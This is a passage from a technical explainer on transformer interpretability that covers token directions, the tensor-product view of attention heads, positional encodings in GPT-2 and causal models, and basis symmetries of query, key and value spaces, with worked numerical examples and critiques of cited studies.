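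An angle near 90° doesn't establish that a layer's output lies in a subspace that the unembedding discards, as Oskin describes it. Suppose the final logits are (1, −1, 0, 0) and a layer contributes (0, 0, 1, −1). The angle is 90°, yet the layer raises the third token's logit. W_U maps a vector to zero only if the vector is orthogonal to every row, and 50,257 rows can easily span all 768 dimensions. W_U does respond very weakly to some directions. Oskin cites work by Stolfo and colleagues on "entropy neurons", which write almost exclusively in such directions and change the model's confidence through the final normalisation. But his breakdown of the logits shows many layers promoting other tokens, with contributions that largely cancel.

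An intervention provides better evidence. Attention averages value vectors from different positions, and Oskin reasons that if these vectors contained next-token predictions, averaging would blur the predictions together. He rotated the value vectors of trained models towards the vocabulary read-out, which increased the loss 64 times as much as random rotations of the same size at 10° and 84 times as much at 20°. When he let each position keep its own rotated value, without averaging, the ratios fell to 1.05 and 1.14.

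So the damage clearly depends on mixing between positions, but it is less clear that blurred predictions cause it. If the rotation pushes values at many positions in a similar direction, averaging preserves the push, whereas more varied pushes partly cancel. A control that pushed all values towards one direction unrelated to the prediction would help separate these explanations. Oskin calls his account an inference from the measurement. The account also doesn't directly explain the angles of the MLP outputs, since MLP layers don't mix information between positions. He suggests that MLP layers write in directions away from the vocabulary directions because the content they work with already lies away from them.

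Oskin also tested what happens when training pushes every layer towards the final logits. With a penalty on the angle, six of fifteen runs produced usable models with nearly normal perplexity (19.5, against 19.2 without the penalty). But the effective number of dimensions in the first seven layers fell from about 25 to 14. He measured this with the participation ratio,

(Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²,

where the λ_i are the variances along the stream's principal axes. It is 768 if the variance is equal in all directions and 1 if it all lies in one. The models also reached their answers in a strange way. On average, MLP layers contributed +9,103 to the logit of the predicted token and attention layers −8,113, so most of the two contributions cancelled. Early layers can therefore align with the vocabulary without an obvious loss of quality, although the usual models don't work like this.

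Oskin aligned two of the ordinary models by their read-outs, which matched well though not perfectly (R² = 0.81). Even after this alignment, the directions that the two models used for the same concepts in intermediate layers were 89.7° apart on average, about what random orientations would give. The shared vocabulary provides a common frame for the predictions of different models, but in his models it did not provide one for their intermediate concepts.

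These results come from models with about 125 million parameters, and four of the nine ordinary runs failed. The experiments don't show whether larger models keep their values away from the vocabulary directions for the same reason.

### The predicted token as an anchor

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) singles out one token direction, the row of W_U for the token the model is about to predict. Guda calls this row a "content-defined privileged anchor" because the text determines which row it is. The study covers 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and residual streams of 2,880 to 8,192 dimensions.

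For each prompt, Guda removes the component of the stream along this row. He then uses D for the directions in which the remainders vary most across prompts, S for the next most variable directions, and F for everything else. On short questions with a fixed one-word answer, the participation ratio of D was about 4 in the ten instruction-tuned models and didn't grow with the width of the stream. On open-ended prompts, it averaged 13.6.

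The row of W_U for the predicted token was nearly perpendicular to the main directions of variation, at 84–87° averaged over layers. Guda interprets this as a way to protect the prediction from unrelated variation. However, random directions are also nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is typically about 89° from any given axis and about 85° from a 30-dimensional subspace. The measured angle would therefore be remarkable only if it differed from the angle for a random direction or another token's row. It also depends on any vector added to all rows of W_U, which has no effect on predictions.

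Guda applied a fixed random rotation within D about 70% of the way through the model, at every step of text generation. This changed the first generated token for 64% of prompts, and 42% of the outputs switched to a different kind of response, for example from continuing a story to discussing the request. Rotating within S changed the first token for 28% of prompts, and the texts diverged after 5.6 tokens on average, compared with 22.9 tokens for a random set of 12 directions.

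These results show that directions with more variance matter sooner, but not that their order depends on the predicted token. D and S are both orthogonal to the anchor by construction, and Guda uses "proximity to the prediction" to mean their rank by variance after he has removed the anchor. Ranking directions by variance alone, without using the vocabulary, might well give a similar order.

Guda compared his method with a ranking by variance on one measure, how much nearby prompts cluster within each part of the space. The difference between the parts was larger with his method for all ten models and all three sets of prompts. The ranking by variance recovered 80% of that difference for the most uniform prompts and 46% for the most varied. But the comparison also changed how he divided the space, so, as he acknowledges, it doesn't isolate the effect of the anchor. He proposes repeating the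 analysis with other tokens as anchors, which would be a much more direct test. The predicted token's direction is special because of what W_U does with it, but it is still unproven that the rest of the stream is organised around that direction.

### Directions for words a model might say later

Gurnee and colleagues keep one direction per token but let it change from layer to layer. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, asks how a small change to the stream at layer l would affect the final stream at the same position and at later ones. A matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian, gives the answer for one text. Averaging over positions and a thousand texts produces a single matrix J_l for each layer, and the token scores for a stream vector h are

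W_U norm(J_l h).

The logit lens is the special case in which J_l is the identity. Each row of W_U J_l is the direction for one token at layer l. If we rotate the whole model by R, J_l becomes R J_l Rᵀ and the scores don't change.

In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens often showed words that were neither in the text nor predicted to come next. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, "nine" appeared in intermediate layers and "seven" in later ones. In the last few layers, the lens showed the next token of the copied sentence instead.

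There are more tokens than dimensions, so the token directions can span the whole residual stream, and combinations of them can produce almost any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of vectors that a small number of token directions, usually at most 25, can produce with positive weights. This set is not a subspace, because the sum of two such vectors may need 50 directions. The limit of 25 is somewhat arbitrary, though it matches the number of directions they typically found active at once.

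They then split the model's vectors for various concepts into a part in the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. To test which part affects what the model reports, they asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and swapped the vector for its choice with the vector for another item. Swapping the J-lens directions put the new item among the top five predictions in 88% of trials. Swapping only the J-space parts of the concept vectors did so in 59% of trials, and swapping the remainders, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%.

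Part of this follows from the method, since the J-lens selects directions by their average effect on the words a model produces. A second experiment is more informative because its tasks played no part in selecting the directions. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position over a range of layers. Over the widest range, accuracy on questions requiring two steps of recall fell to nearly zero, while the model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its intermediate steps.

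Oskin applied W_U to each layer's output without correcting for depth. Given these findings, an output he measured at 90° to the final logits may still represent a word in that layer's own directions. The two studies used very different models, and nobody has yet applied both measurements to the same model.

The J-lens has directions only for concepts that correspond to a single token, and its token lists are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues can't rule out that those layers contain similar information that an average linear map fails to detect.

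## Position space: how attention moves information between places in the text

Attention moves information between positions with a matrix called the attention pattern, A. The model computes A from each text, whereas the matrices that act on features are weights, which stay the same from one text to the next.

We can represent both kinds of operation by writing the residual stream as a matrix X with one row per position and one column per feature coordinate, the transpose of the earlier 768 × 1,024 grid. For "Hello world" in GPT-2 small, X is 2 × 768. Multiplying X by a matrix on the left mixes its rows and so acts on position space, while multiplying on the right mixes its columns and acts on feature space. Applying W to the vector at every position gives XWᵀ.

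### Tensor products

The tensor product of a vector a in position space and a vector b in feature space is the matrix a ⊗ b whose entry in row i and column j is a_i b_j. For example, (1, 2) ⊗ (3, 1) has rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). Every position holds a multiple of b. Most states of the residual stream aren't a single product like this, but every state is a sum of such products.

Matrices combine in the same way. If A acts on position space and W on feature space, A ⊗ W is the linear map with

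(A ⊗ W)(a ⊗ b) = Aa ⊗ Wb.

Because every X is a sum of products, this rule determines what the map does to any X, namely (A ⊗ W)X = AXWᵀ. Applying B ⊗ V first and A ⊗ W second gives A(BXVᵀ)Wᵀ = (AB)X(WV)ᵀ, so

(A ⊗ W)(B ⊗ V) = AB ⊗ WV.

With I for the identity, I ⊗ W applies W at each position separately, and A ⊗ I mixes positions without changing the features.

### A head in one expression

A head computes a value at each position, takes weighted sums over positions and maps the results back to feature space. Elhage and colleagues write the three steps as tensor products and multiply them:

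(I ⊗ W_O)(A ⊗ I)(I ⊗ W_V) = A ⊗ W_O W_V = A ⊗ W_OV.

Suppose feature space has two dimensions and the head's value space has one. Let "Hello" have the vector (4, 3) and "world" the vector (6, 7). Let W_V be the row (1, 2) and W_O the column (1, −1), so W_OV has rows (1, 2) and (−1, −2). The attention pattern has rows (1, 0) and (0.7, 0.3), as in the earlier example.

The values are 4 + 2·3 = 10 and 6 + 2·7 = 20. The weighted sums are 10 at the first position and 0.7·10 + 0.3·20 = 13 at the second, so the head writes (10, −10) and (13, −13). Mixing the positions first gives the same result. The second row of AX is 0.7(4, 3) + 0.3(6, 7) = (4.6, 4.2), and W_OV maps it to (13, −13). *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026) works through a complete model almost this small, with eight positions and two-dimensional embeddings, and describes each row of a head's output as a message to the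 row's position.

If we stack the two rows of X into one column (4, 3, 6, 7), A ⊗ W_OV becomes an ordinary 4 × 4 matrix made of four blocks:

| | from "Hello" | from "world" |
|---|---|---|
| to "Hello" | 1 · W_OV | 0 |
| to "world" | 0.7 · W_OV | 0.3 · W_OV |

Every block of the stacked matrix is a multiple of the same W_OV, so at GPT-2 small's full context length, the roughly 1.6 million entries in A and W_OV determine all of the matrix's roughly 618 billion. A head that takes 70% of its input from one position therefore takes 70% of everything W_V reads there. A single head can't take one property mostly from one word and another mostly from a different word, but a layer can, because it adds the outputs of several heads.

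This restriction causes recognisable errors. Suppose a head predicts "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" by attending to "keep" from both "in" and "at". What it copies from "keep" doesn't depend on which word it attends from, so it also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such combinations in the weights of one-layer models.

### What freezing the patterns makes linear

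With the attention patterns frozen, each head's A ⊗ W_OV is a fixed linear map, and we can multiply out a whole attention-only model without normalisation. If T has one one-hot token per row, the logits of a one-layer model are

(I ⊗ W_U)(I ⊗ I + Σ_h A_h ⊗ W_OV,h)(I ⊗ W_E)T

= (I ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A_h ⊗ W_U W_OV,h W_E)T,

where h runs over the heads. The first term is the table of the model with no layers. Each head adds another table from tokens to logits, and A_h determines which earlier tokens it applies to and how strongly. If the model adds position vectors to the stream, they contribute a further term that doesn't depend on the tokens.

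The formula is exact for the text that supplied the attention patterns, but it can be wrong for other texts. Replacing "Hello" with "Goodbye" might change the weight A_21 from 0.7 to 0.4, but the frozen model would still use 0.7. The formula shows how the parts of one run add up to the logits, but it doesn't explain why the heads attended where they did.

### Two heads in sequence

If a head in a later layer takes its values from what an earlier head wrote, the combined effect is

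(A₂ ⊗ W₂)(A₁ ⊗ W₁) = A₂A₁ ⊗ W₂W₁,

where W₁ and W₂ are the heads' W_OV matrices. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. The entries of A₂A₁ are never negative and each row sums to 1, so the product is itself an attention pattern. With normalisation, it becomes A₂DA₁, where the diagonal matrix D divides the vector at each position by its own root mean square.

If both heads attend to the previous token, then for three positions each pattern has rows (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), since the first position can attend only to itself. The last row of the product is (1, 0, 0), so the third position receives information from two places back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but not heads that attend two tokens back, and they suggest that virtual heads may make the second kind unnecessary.

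GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, so virtual heads could in principle contribute a lot. Elhage and colleagues measured their contribution in a two-layer model by running it repeatedly with its attention patterns frozen. In the first run, they saved each head's output but added nothing to the stream, which left only the direct path from tokens to logits. In the next, they added the saved outputs to the stream in place of the newly computed ones, which included paths through one head but not two. The loss fell only slightly when a further run included paths through two heads, so virtual heads mattered little in that model. Elhage and colleagues thought they might matter more in larger models.

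The product formula covers only paths through values. If the first head changes the second head's queries or keys, it changes A₂. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, depend on a change to their keys. Suppose a text contains "Barack Obama" and later "Barack" again. An earlier head that attends to the previous token has already written "Barack" into the stream at the position of "Obama". The induction head uses this to compute its key there. The query from the second "Barack" matches that key, so the induction head attends to "Obama" and raises that token's logit. A₂ alone doesn't show that this match depends on the earlier head.

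### Convolution as attention with fixed patterns

A convolution applies the same weights at every position to neighbours at fixed distances. For example, y_i = W₀x_i + W₁x_{i−1} combines each vector with the one before it. If S is the matrix that replaces each row of X with the row above, this is

(I ⊗ W₀ + S ⊗ W₁)X.

A convolution is a sum of terms S_v ⊗ W_v, one for each offset v. Elhage and colleagues therefore describe attention as a generalisation of convolution, with heads in place of offsets. A head can attend at a fixed offset, but it can also attend to the most recent verb, for example, however far back it is. They credit Cordonnier and colleagues with working out the equivalence in detail and finding many heads with fixed offsets in vision models.

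For a transformer, the match is exact only under some conditions. With W₀ = 1 and W₁ = −1, a convolution turns the sequence (2, 5, 9) into the differences (2, 3, 4), treating the missing entry before the first as zero. Softmax can't produce a row of zeros, so the first position has to attend to itself and the result is (0, 3, 4). A special token at the start with a value of zero would fix this. Softmax also can only approach a weight of 1. One head's W_OV has rank at most 64 in GPT-2 small, so an arbitrary W_v for a single offset would need all 12 heads of a layer.

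### The substitution test for positions

To change the basis of position space, we would replace X with MX. Linear steps that act on each position separately allow this, because M ⊗ I and I ⊗ W commute. Attention with frozen patterns also allows it if we replace A with MAM⁻¹. Only the nonlinear steps fix the axes of position space.

Suppose the input to a ReLU neuron is 1 at the first position and −1 at the second, so its outputs are 1 and 0. Rotating position space by 45 degrees turns the inputs into (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves these unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Rotating before GELU or normalisation and rotating back afterwards also changes the outputs. For normalisation, this is because it divides each row by that row's root mean square, and a mixture of two rows has a different root mean square.

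Softmax is another obstacle because it produces positive weights that sum to 1 across positions. Rotating the pattern with rows (1, 0) and (0.7, 0.3) by a quarter turn gives a matrix whose first row is (0.3, −0.7), which no softmax can produce. The model stores no weights on the position axis that could correct for this, apart from the position vectors in W_P.

Permutations pass if the model has no mask and no position information. Let P reorder the rows of X. The scores change from S to PSPᵀ, and softmax turns them into PAPᵀ. The head then computes

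(PAPᵀ)(PX)W_OVᵀ = P(AXW_OVᵀ),

which is its old output in the new order. MLP and normalisation layers process rows separately, so the same holds for the whole model. This property is permutation equivariance. In such a model, each word in "dog bites man" would receive exactly the same vector as in "man bites dog". Position space would have a privileged basis, but the order of its axes would be arbitrary.

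### What the causal mask adds

GPT-2's causal mask prevents each position from attending to later ones, which removes this freedom to permute positions. The first position can attend to one position, the second to two, and so on, so no permutation except the identity preserves the mask. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) credits Tsai and colleagues (2019) with showing that causal attention is not permutation-equivariant.

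Breaking this symmetry doesn't guarantee that the final prediction depends on order. *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (Irie, 2025) compares the sequences (a, b, c) and (b, a, c). In a single attention layer, the last position computes the same weighted sum over the three tokens for both sequences, so its output is the same. But the first position attends only to a in one sequence and only to b in the other. A second layer can use this difference, so models with two or more layers can distinguish the sequences without explicit position information.

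Uniform attention makes the effect easy to calculate. If each of three positions attends equally to itself and all earlier positions, A has rows (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). After one layer, the last position gives each token a weight of ⅓. After two such layers, ignoring skip connections, its weights are the last row of A², about (0.61, 0.28, 0.11). The earliest token now has the most influence because the first layer already mixed it into every later position.

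Language models also work in practice without position encodings. By Irie's account, he and colleagues trained such models with 12, 24 and 42 layers in 2019, and Haviv and colleagues (2022) and Kazemnejad and colleagues (2023) later rediscovered the result. In the 2019 experiments, models trained on books generally did better without the encodings, while later experiments found slight losses. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that models without encodings generalised best to longer inputs on reasoning-related tasks.

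How such models represent position is less clear. Kazemnejad and colleagues proposed that the mask lets them simulate an ordinary position encoding. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) tested this with training data in which the relevant information tended to appear at particular places. Models with sinusoidal or rotary encodings could learn a preference for either end of the sequence, while those with only a causal mask could learn one only for the beginning. This is evidence against a general-purpose simulated encoding, at least in the models tested, and fits the early bias in A². *Position Information Emerges* instead suggests that the similarity of nearby embeddings carries position information. Uniform averaging would create such similarity, because the averages at positions 100 and 101 have 100 tokens in common.

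*A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (2026) formalises an attention head as a process that moves through a text from left to right. The head keeps an accumulated state for the earlier tokens and adds the current key and value to it, without receiving the position number.

### Adding positions to feature space

GPT-2 does receive that number through W_P, which maps each axis of position space to a vector in feature space. Like the token directions, these vectors have definite meanings, but they rotate with the stream, so they don't give feature space a privileged basis.

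Some models use fixed sinusoidal vectors instead. A pair of feature coordinates at position i then contains

p_i = (cos ωi, sin ωi)

for some angle ω. If ω is 30 degrees, positions 0, 1 and 2 have the vectors (1, 0), (0.87, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.87). Moving on by one place always rotates the vector by 30 degrees, wherever we start. A single pair would repeat after 12 places, so the encoding uses many pairs with different angles.

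This lets a fixed matrix find a relative position. Let R be the rotation that sends p_j to p_{j+1}. If the part of W_QK that acts on these coordinates equals R, the score between positions i and j includes

p_iᵀRp_j = cos(ω(i − j − 1)).

The score is highest when j = i − 1, so with enough different angles the head attends to the previous token. Elhage and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why some heads in their one-layer models attend more to tokens at particular distances.

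Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, use the same operation in a theory of training. Their matrix M maps each position vector to its predecessor, so M² moves back two places and M³ three. They prove that if an attention-only model's weights start as combinations of a small set of matrices, including powers of M, they keep that form under gradient descent. The proof covers a class of tasks that includes continuing repeated sequences. They did not prove that weights starting in other forms approach this one, although their experiments suggest that they do.

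### The helix in GPT-2

GPT-2 learned its position vectors from data, but they have a similar structure. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found that three directions account for 90% of the variance in GPT-2 small's position vectors. Plotted along these directions, successive positions trace out a helix. The same shape appeared in eight of nine GPT-2 models, including five trained at Stanford. It was much weaker in the ninth, GPT-2 XL, and Yedidia had no explanation for this.

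The first position was always an outlier, so Yedidia left it out of the plots. The last position was an outlier too. In OpenAI's models, the first 100 or so positions also spread into other dimensions. Leaving them out made the helix cleaner and increased the share of variance that three dimensions explain.

A helix combines a circle with a line, so moving forward one position is approximately a fixed rotation plus a fixed step. Readers of Yedidia's post suggested that this makes it easy for heads to look back a fixed number of tokens. A straight line would also allow this, but 1,024 well-separated points on a line need vectors of very different lengths, and normalisation removes most differences in length. A circle keeps the length constant but eventually repeats. The helix could be a compromise between the two, though nobody in the discussion tested this explanation.

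Gibson (2025) found in three GPT-2 models that the lengths of the position vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 positions. That would help these models, because a longer position vector increases the divisor in LayerNorm and so weakens the token's part of the stream.

### Can we separate position from content?

At the start of GPT-2, token and position information are easy to separate because they come from different matrices, W_E and W_P, which mostly use different directions. In response to a reader's question, Yedidia plotted both sets of vectors and confirmed that the token embeddings mostly avoid the three dimensions of the helix. The layers can therefore read position from the sum of the two embeddings with little interference from the tokens.

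Later layers mix positional and semantic information. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) averaged GPT-2's intermediate states across texts and layers and found clear positional patterns along all six principal directions it plotted. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) splits each layer's state into a positional vector, which is the average of the states at that position over many texts, and a semantic vector, which is the remainder. Rotating the residual stream rotates both vectors, so the split doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

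The semantic part may still contain information about position. Suppose one coordinate is 1 or 3 at the first position, depending on the text, and 5 or 11 at the second. Subtracting the averages, 2 and 8, leaves −1 or 1 at the first position and −3 or 3 at the second. These remainders average zero at both positions, but their size still depends on the position.

Some of GPT-2's heads use position almost independently of content. Many models have attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention from almost everywhere. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) compared the positional part of each key with the query bias, a constant vector that a head adds to every query. In layers 4 to 11, the first position's keys generally pointed in a similar direction to the bias, while other positions' keys tended to point away from it. The bias therefore raises the first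 position's score relative to the others for every query.

### Absolute position in models without position vectors

Most recent open models use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys so that attention scores depend on position only through the distance between tokens. These models still distinguish absolute positions. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) traces this to two consequences of the causal mask.

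Even if the score between positions i and j depends only on their distance, attention can depend on absolute position in two ways. First, softmax divides by a sum over every position that i can attend to, and this sum has more terms later in the text. If all scores are equal, each weight is ½ at the second position but 1/100 at the hundredth. Second, the first position can attend only to itself, so its residual stream state in every layer depends only on the first token. Later positions can use this state as a fixed reference point.

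Ruscio and colleagues measured how much absolute positions improve a prediction of attention that already uses distance in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. The improvement was small, at most 0.05 to 0.24 of the variance for any head, and most of it came from the first 25 tokens. When they removed the mask without retraining, 9% to 35% of the effect remained, and they attribute this remainder to the residual stream.

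This division is uncertain. Removing the mask also changes the states that later layers receive, and averaging the ratio layer by layer gives the residual stream a much larger share, 62% in Llama and 66% in Mistral. The regression as written also predicts scores before the softmax, and the divisor in the same layer cannot affect those scores. A more direct intervention supports the role of the first token. In Llama, replacing the embedding of the marker that begins every text removed 40% of the remaining effect at early positions.

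The same marker largely determines where the attention sink forms. When Ruscio and colleagues moved it eight places along, it received 92% of the attention from later positions in one Llama head and 94% in one Mistral head. In Llama, the first position also remained a strong sink, receiving up to 59% of the attention. But its share fell below 5% when it held an uncommon token instead of the marker, so most of the effect comes from the token rather than its position.

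## Head spaces: queries, keys and values

An attention pattern depends on the residual stream only through queries and keys, which have 64 coordinates each in GPT-2 small. The values a head moves also have 64 coordinates but lie in a separate space. No operation in a GPT-2 head acts on these coordinates one at a time, so the choice of axes is even freer than in the residual stream. Some newer designs, such as rotary encoding, remove part of this freedom.

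### Stacked heads and separate heads

Most code stacks the results r¹, …, r¹² of a layer's 12 heads into one column and multiplies it by a single 768 × 768 matrix. If we cut this matrix into 12 blocks of 64 columns, one for each head, the block for head h is W_O^h, and the product is

W_O¹ r¹ + W_O² r² + … + W_O¹² r¹².

Suppose two heads with one-dimensional value spaces produce the results 13 and 5, and their W_O blocks are the columns (1, −1) and (2, 0). The combined matrix has rows (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and it sends (13, 5) to (23, −13). Adding the heads' separate outputs, (13, −13) and (10, 0), gives the same vector. Elhage and colleagues say programmers often prefer the combined form because one large multiplication is more efficient.

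The stacked column has as many coordinates as the residual stream only because GPT-2 has 12 heads of 64 dimensions, and the two spaces are otherwise unrelated. An engineer can change the basis within each head's part of the column but can't mix coordinates from different heads, because each head averages its values with its own attention pattern. Swapping whole heads doesn't change the output, since the order of a sum doesn't matter.

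### Two products of rank 64

A head's four matrices affect the model only through two products, W_QK and W_OV. The score between positions i and j, before the division by 8, is x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, and the head writes Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j to position i. Each product has rank at most 64, so it sends at least 704 independent directions of the 768-dimensional stream to zero. Software keeps the factors separate because multiplying by the full products would be "horribly inefficient", as Elhage and colleagues put it.

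### The substitution test inside a head

If we replace W_Q by M W_Q, every query q becomes Mq. To keep the scores the same, we replace W_K by M⁻ᵀ W_K, where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of M:

(Mq)ᵀ(M⁻ᵀk) = qᵀMᵀM⁻ᵀk = qᵀk.

For example, q = (1, 2) and k = (3, 1) give the score 3 + 2 = 5. Let M have rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), so that M⁻ᵀ has rows (½, 0) and (−½, 1). The query becomes Mq = (4, 2), the key becomes M⁻ᵀk = (1.5, −0.5), and the score is still 6 − 1 = 5. But the second coordinate's contribution to the score changes from 2 to −1. So neither a query coordinate nor its contribution to the score has a meaning independent of the basis.

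Some papers, including *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026), allow only rotations and reflections here. François and Ravera apply the same matrix to queries and keys, and no other matrices then preserve every dot product. Using a different matrix for the keys gives the larger group that Zhao and colleagues list in their survey.

For values, replacing W_V with N W_V and W_O with W_O N⁻¹ leaves the head's output unchanged for any invertible matrix N. This works because attention's weighted average commutes with N: Σ_j A_ij N v_j = N Σ_j A_ij v_j. The N⁻¹ in the new output matrix then cancels N. N doesn't have to equal M, the matrix used for queries and keys, and each head can have its own M and N. W_QK and W_OV stay the same for any choice of M and N.

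If two attention layers compute the same function, some combination of these changes and a reordering of the heads turns one into the other, provided that all the matrices have full rank (64 here) and no two heads in a layer have the same W_QK. Almost every attention layer meets these conditions. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates this theorem. The second condition is necessary because if two heads had identical attention patterns, part of one head's W_OV could be moved to the other without changing the sum of their outputs.

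We can also check the size of the group by counting parameters. A head's W_Q and W_K together contain 98,304 numbers, but a 768 × 768 matrix of rank 64 has only 64 × (768 + 768 − 64) = 94,208 degrees of freedom. The difference is 4,096, or 64², which is the number of entries in M.

Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, points out that this redundancy shrinks as the number of heads grows. The redundant fraction of the query and key parameters is one half for a single full-width head and 1/(2H) for H proportionally narrower heads, which is about 4% for GPT-2 small. Morrow suggests that multi-head attention may work better partly because it has fewer redundant parameters, but acknowledges that this is surely not the only reason. More heads also give a layer more attention patterns, each with a lower rank, so comparing ordinary models can't isolate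 the effect of redundancy.

### A standard set of axes

Since W_OV doesn't depend on the axes of the value space, we can use it to choose them. The singular value decomposition writes

W_OV = σ_1 u_1 w_1ᵀ + … + σ_64 u_64 w_64ᵀ,

where the w's are perpendicular directions of length 1 in the residual stream, the u's are another such set, and the σ's are positive strengths in decreasing order. The head reads along w_1, multiplies by σ_1 and writes along u_1, and does the same for each of the other pairs. If we choose N so that the rows of W_V become the w's and the columns of W_O become the σu's, each value coordinate has one reading direction and one writing direction.

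The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (−1, −2), which described a head in the "Hello world" example, has one pair of read and write directions. The head reads along (1, 2)/√5 and writes along (1, −1)/√2, with strength √10. When applied to W_QK, the same method pairs each query direction with a key direction.

This choice is convenient, but it doesn't make the axes privileged:

- The signs are arbitrary, and if two strengths are equal, we can rotate the corresponding axes together. If the strengths are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can turn the axes a long way.
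- The decomposition relies on lengths and angles in feature space. It survives a rotation of the residual stream but not a general invertible change, and folding normalisation gains into W_V alters the result.
- The strengths come from the weights alone. A head may have a large σ for a direction that hardly ever occurs in the stream.
- Directions within each set are perpendicular, while features in superposition generally aren't. A head that moves two overlapping features may therefore have singular vectors that match neither.

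Which matrix we decompose also matters. Changing the value basis changes the singular vectors of W_V that lie in the head space, but not the singular vectors of W_OV, which lie in the residual stream. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* criticises work that compares heads by the cosines between such head-space vectors. It contrasts this work with a method by Yamagiwa and colleagues, who compare the subspaces of the residual stream that the heads' matrices use. Replacing W_Q by M W_Q mixes its rows but doesn't change the subspace they span.

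### Tables from tokens to tokens

Another way to give a head's weights a meaning is to extend both products to token space, where the axes are vocabulary items:

W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E and W_U W_OV W_E.

Each entry in the query-key table is the attention score between an attending token and a token it could attend to. Each entry in the output-value table is how much attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. Both tables have rank at most 64. Changes of basis in feature space and head space cancel, so they leave both tables unchanged.

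The tables are exact for a one-layer attention-only model without normalisation or position vectors. In later layers, they leave out whatever earlier layers have added to the stream. Even when the tables are exact, we can't compare scores in different rows of the query-key table, because adding a constant to every score for one query doesn't change the softmax output. Only differences within a row affect attention.

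Elhage and colleagues used these tables in 2021 to study small one-layer models. They described each model as a table of bigrams plus many "skip-trigrams", in which a head at one token attends to an earlier token and changes the probability that a third token comes next. For example, if "Israel" appeared earlier in the text, "nes" was more likely to follow "K", as in "Knesset". The faulty combination "keep in bay" arises because the skip-trigrams are factored into two tables, neither of which contains all three tokens.

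Many skip-trigrams copied a word from earlier in the text. Some heads could copy a word even when its two occurrences were tokenised differently. For example, the tokeniser might store "Ralph" with a leading space as one token but split it into "R" and "alph" without one. At "R", such a head attended to the earlier whole word and predicted "alph".

To detect copying automatically, Elhage and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues of the output-value table. A vector z is an eigenvector of a matrix T with eigenvalue λ if Tz = λz. If λ is positive, a certain combination of tokens raises its own logits. A random matrix would have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many would be complex. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, which suggested that they did a significant amount of copying. Inspection of the tables agreed with this result.

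This test doesn't depend on the value basis. The table W_U W_O W_V W_E has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the 64 × 64 matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O, because swapping the factors W_U W_O and W_V W_E doesn't change the nonzero eigenvalues of their product. Changing the value basis by N turns the smaller matrix into N(W_V W_E W_U W_O)N⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. The table's eigenvalues can change, however, if we add the same vector to every row of W_U, so the test needs a convention for that vector.

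Positive eigenvalues also don't guarantee that every token raises its own logit. The matrix with rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but its first diagonal entry is −1, so the first token lowers its own logit. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, so positive eigenvalues indicate copying on average. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and regarded the test as strong evidence, not proof. They also noticed heads in slightly larger models that seemed to copy gender, number and tense instead of particular tokens, which is harder to define as copying.

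### Rotary encoding privileges planes

Rotary encoding divides the query-key coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with position. In a head with 64 coordinates, there are 32 planes. If plane p turns by θ_p per position, the rotation at position i, written R_i, turns that plane by iθ_p. The score becomes

(R_i q)ᵀ(R_j k) = qᵀ R_{j−i} k,

so it depends on position only through the distance j − i. If one plane turns by 30 degrees per position, and its parts of the query and key are both (1, 0), it contributes 1 to the score at distance 0, about 0.87 at distance 1, and 0 at distance 3.

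The rotation now comes between W_Qᵀ and W_K, so most changes of basis no longer cancel. Suppose we double the first coordinate of every query and halve that of every key. For the query (1, 0) and the key (0, 1), the score at distance 0 is 0 with or without this change. But at a distance where the rotation is a quarter turn, the key becomes (−1, 0), and the change takes the score from −1 to −2.

To find the changes that do work, let Λ multiply the queries and Λ′ the keys. They must satisfy

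Λᵀ R_t Λ′ = R_t

for every distance t. At t = 0 this requires Λᵀ = Λ′⁻¹, as in a head without rotary encoding. Substituting this into the equation gives R_t Λ′ = Λ′ R_t, so Λ′ must commute with the position rotations.

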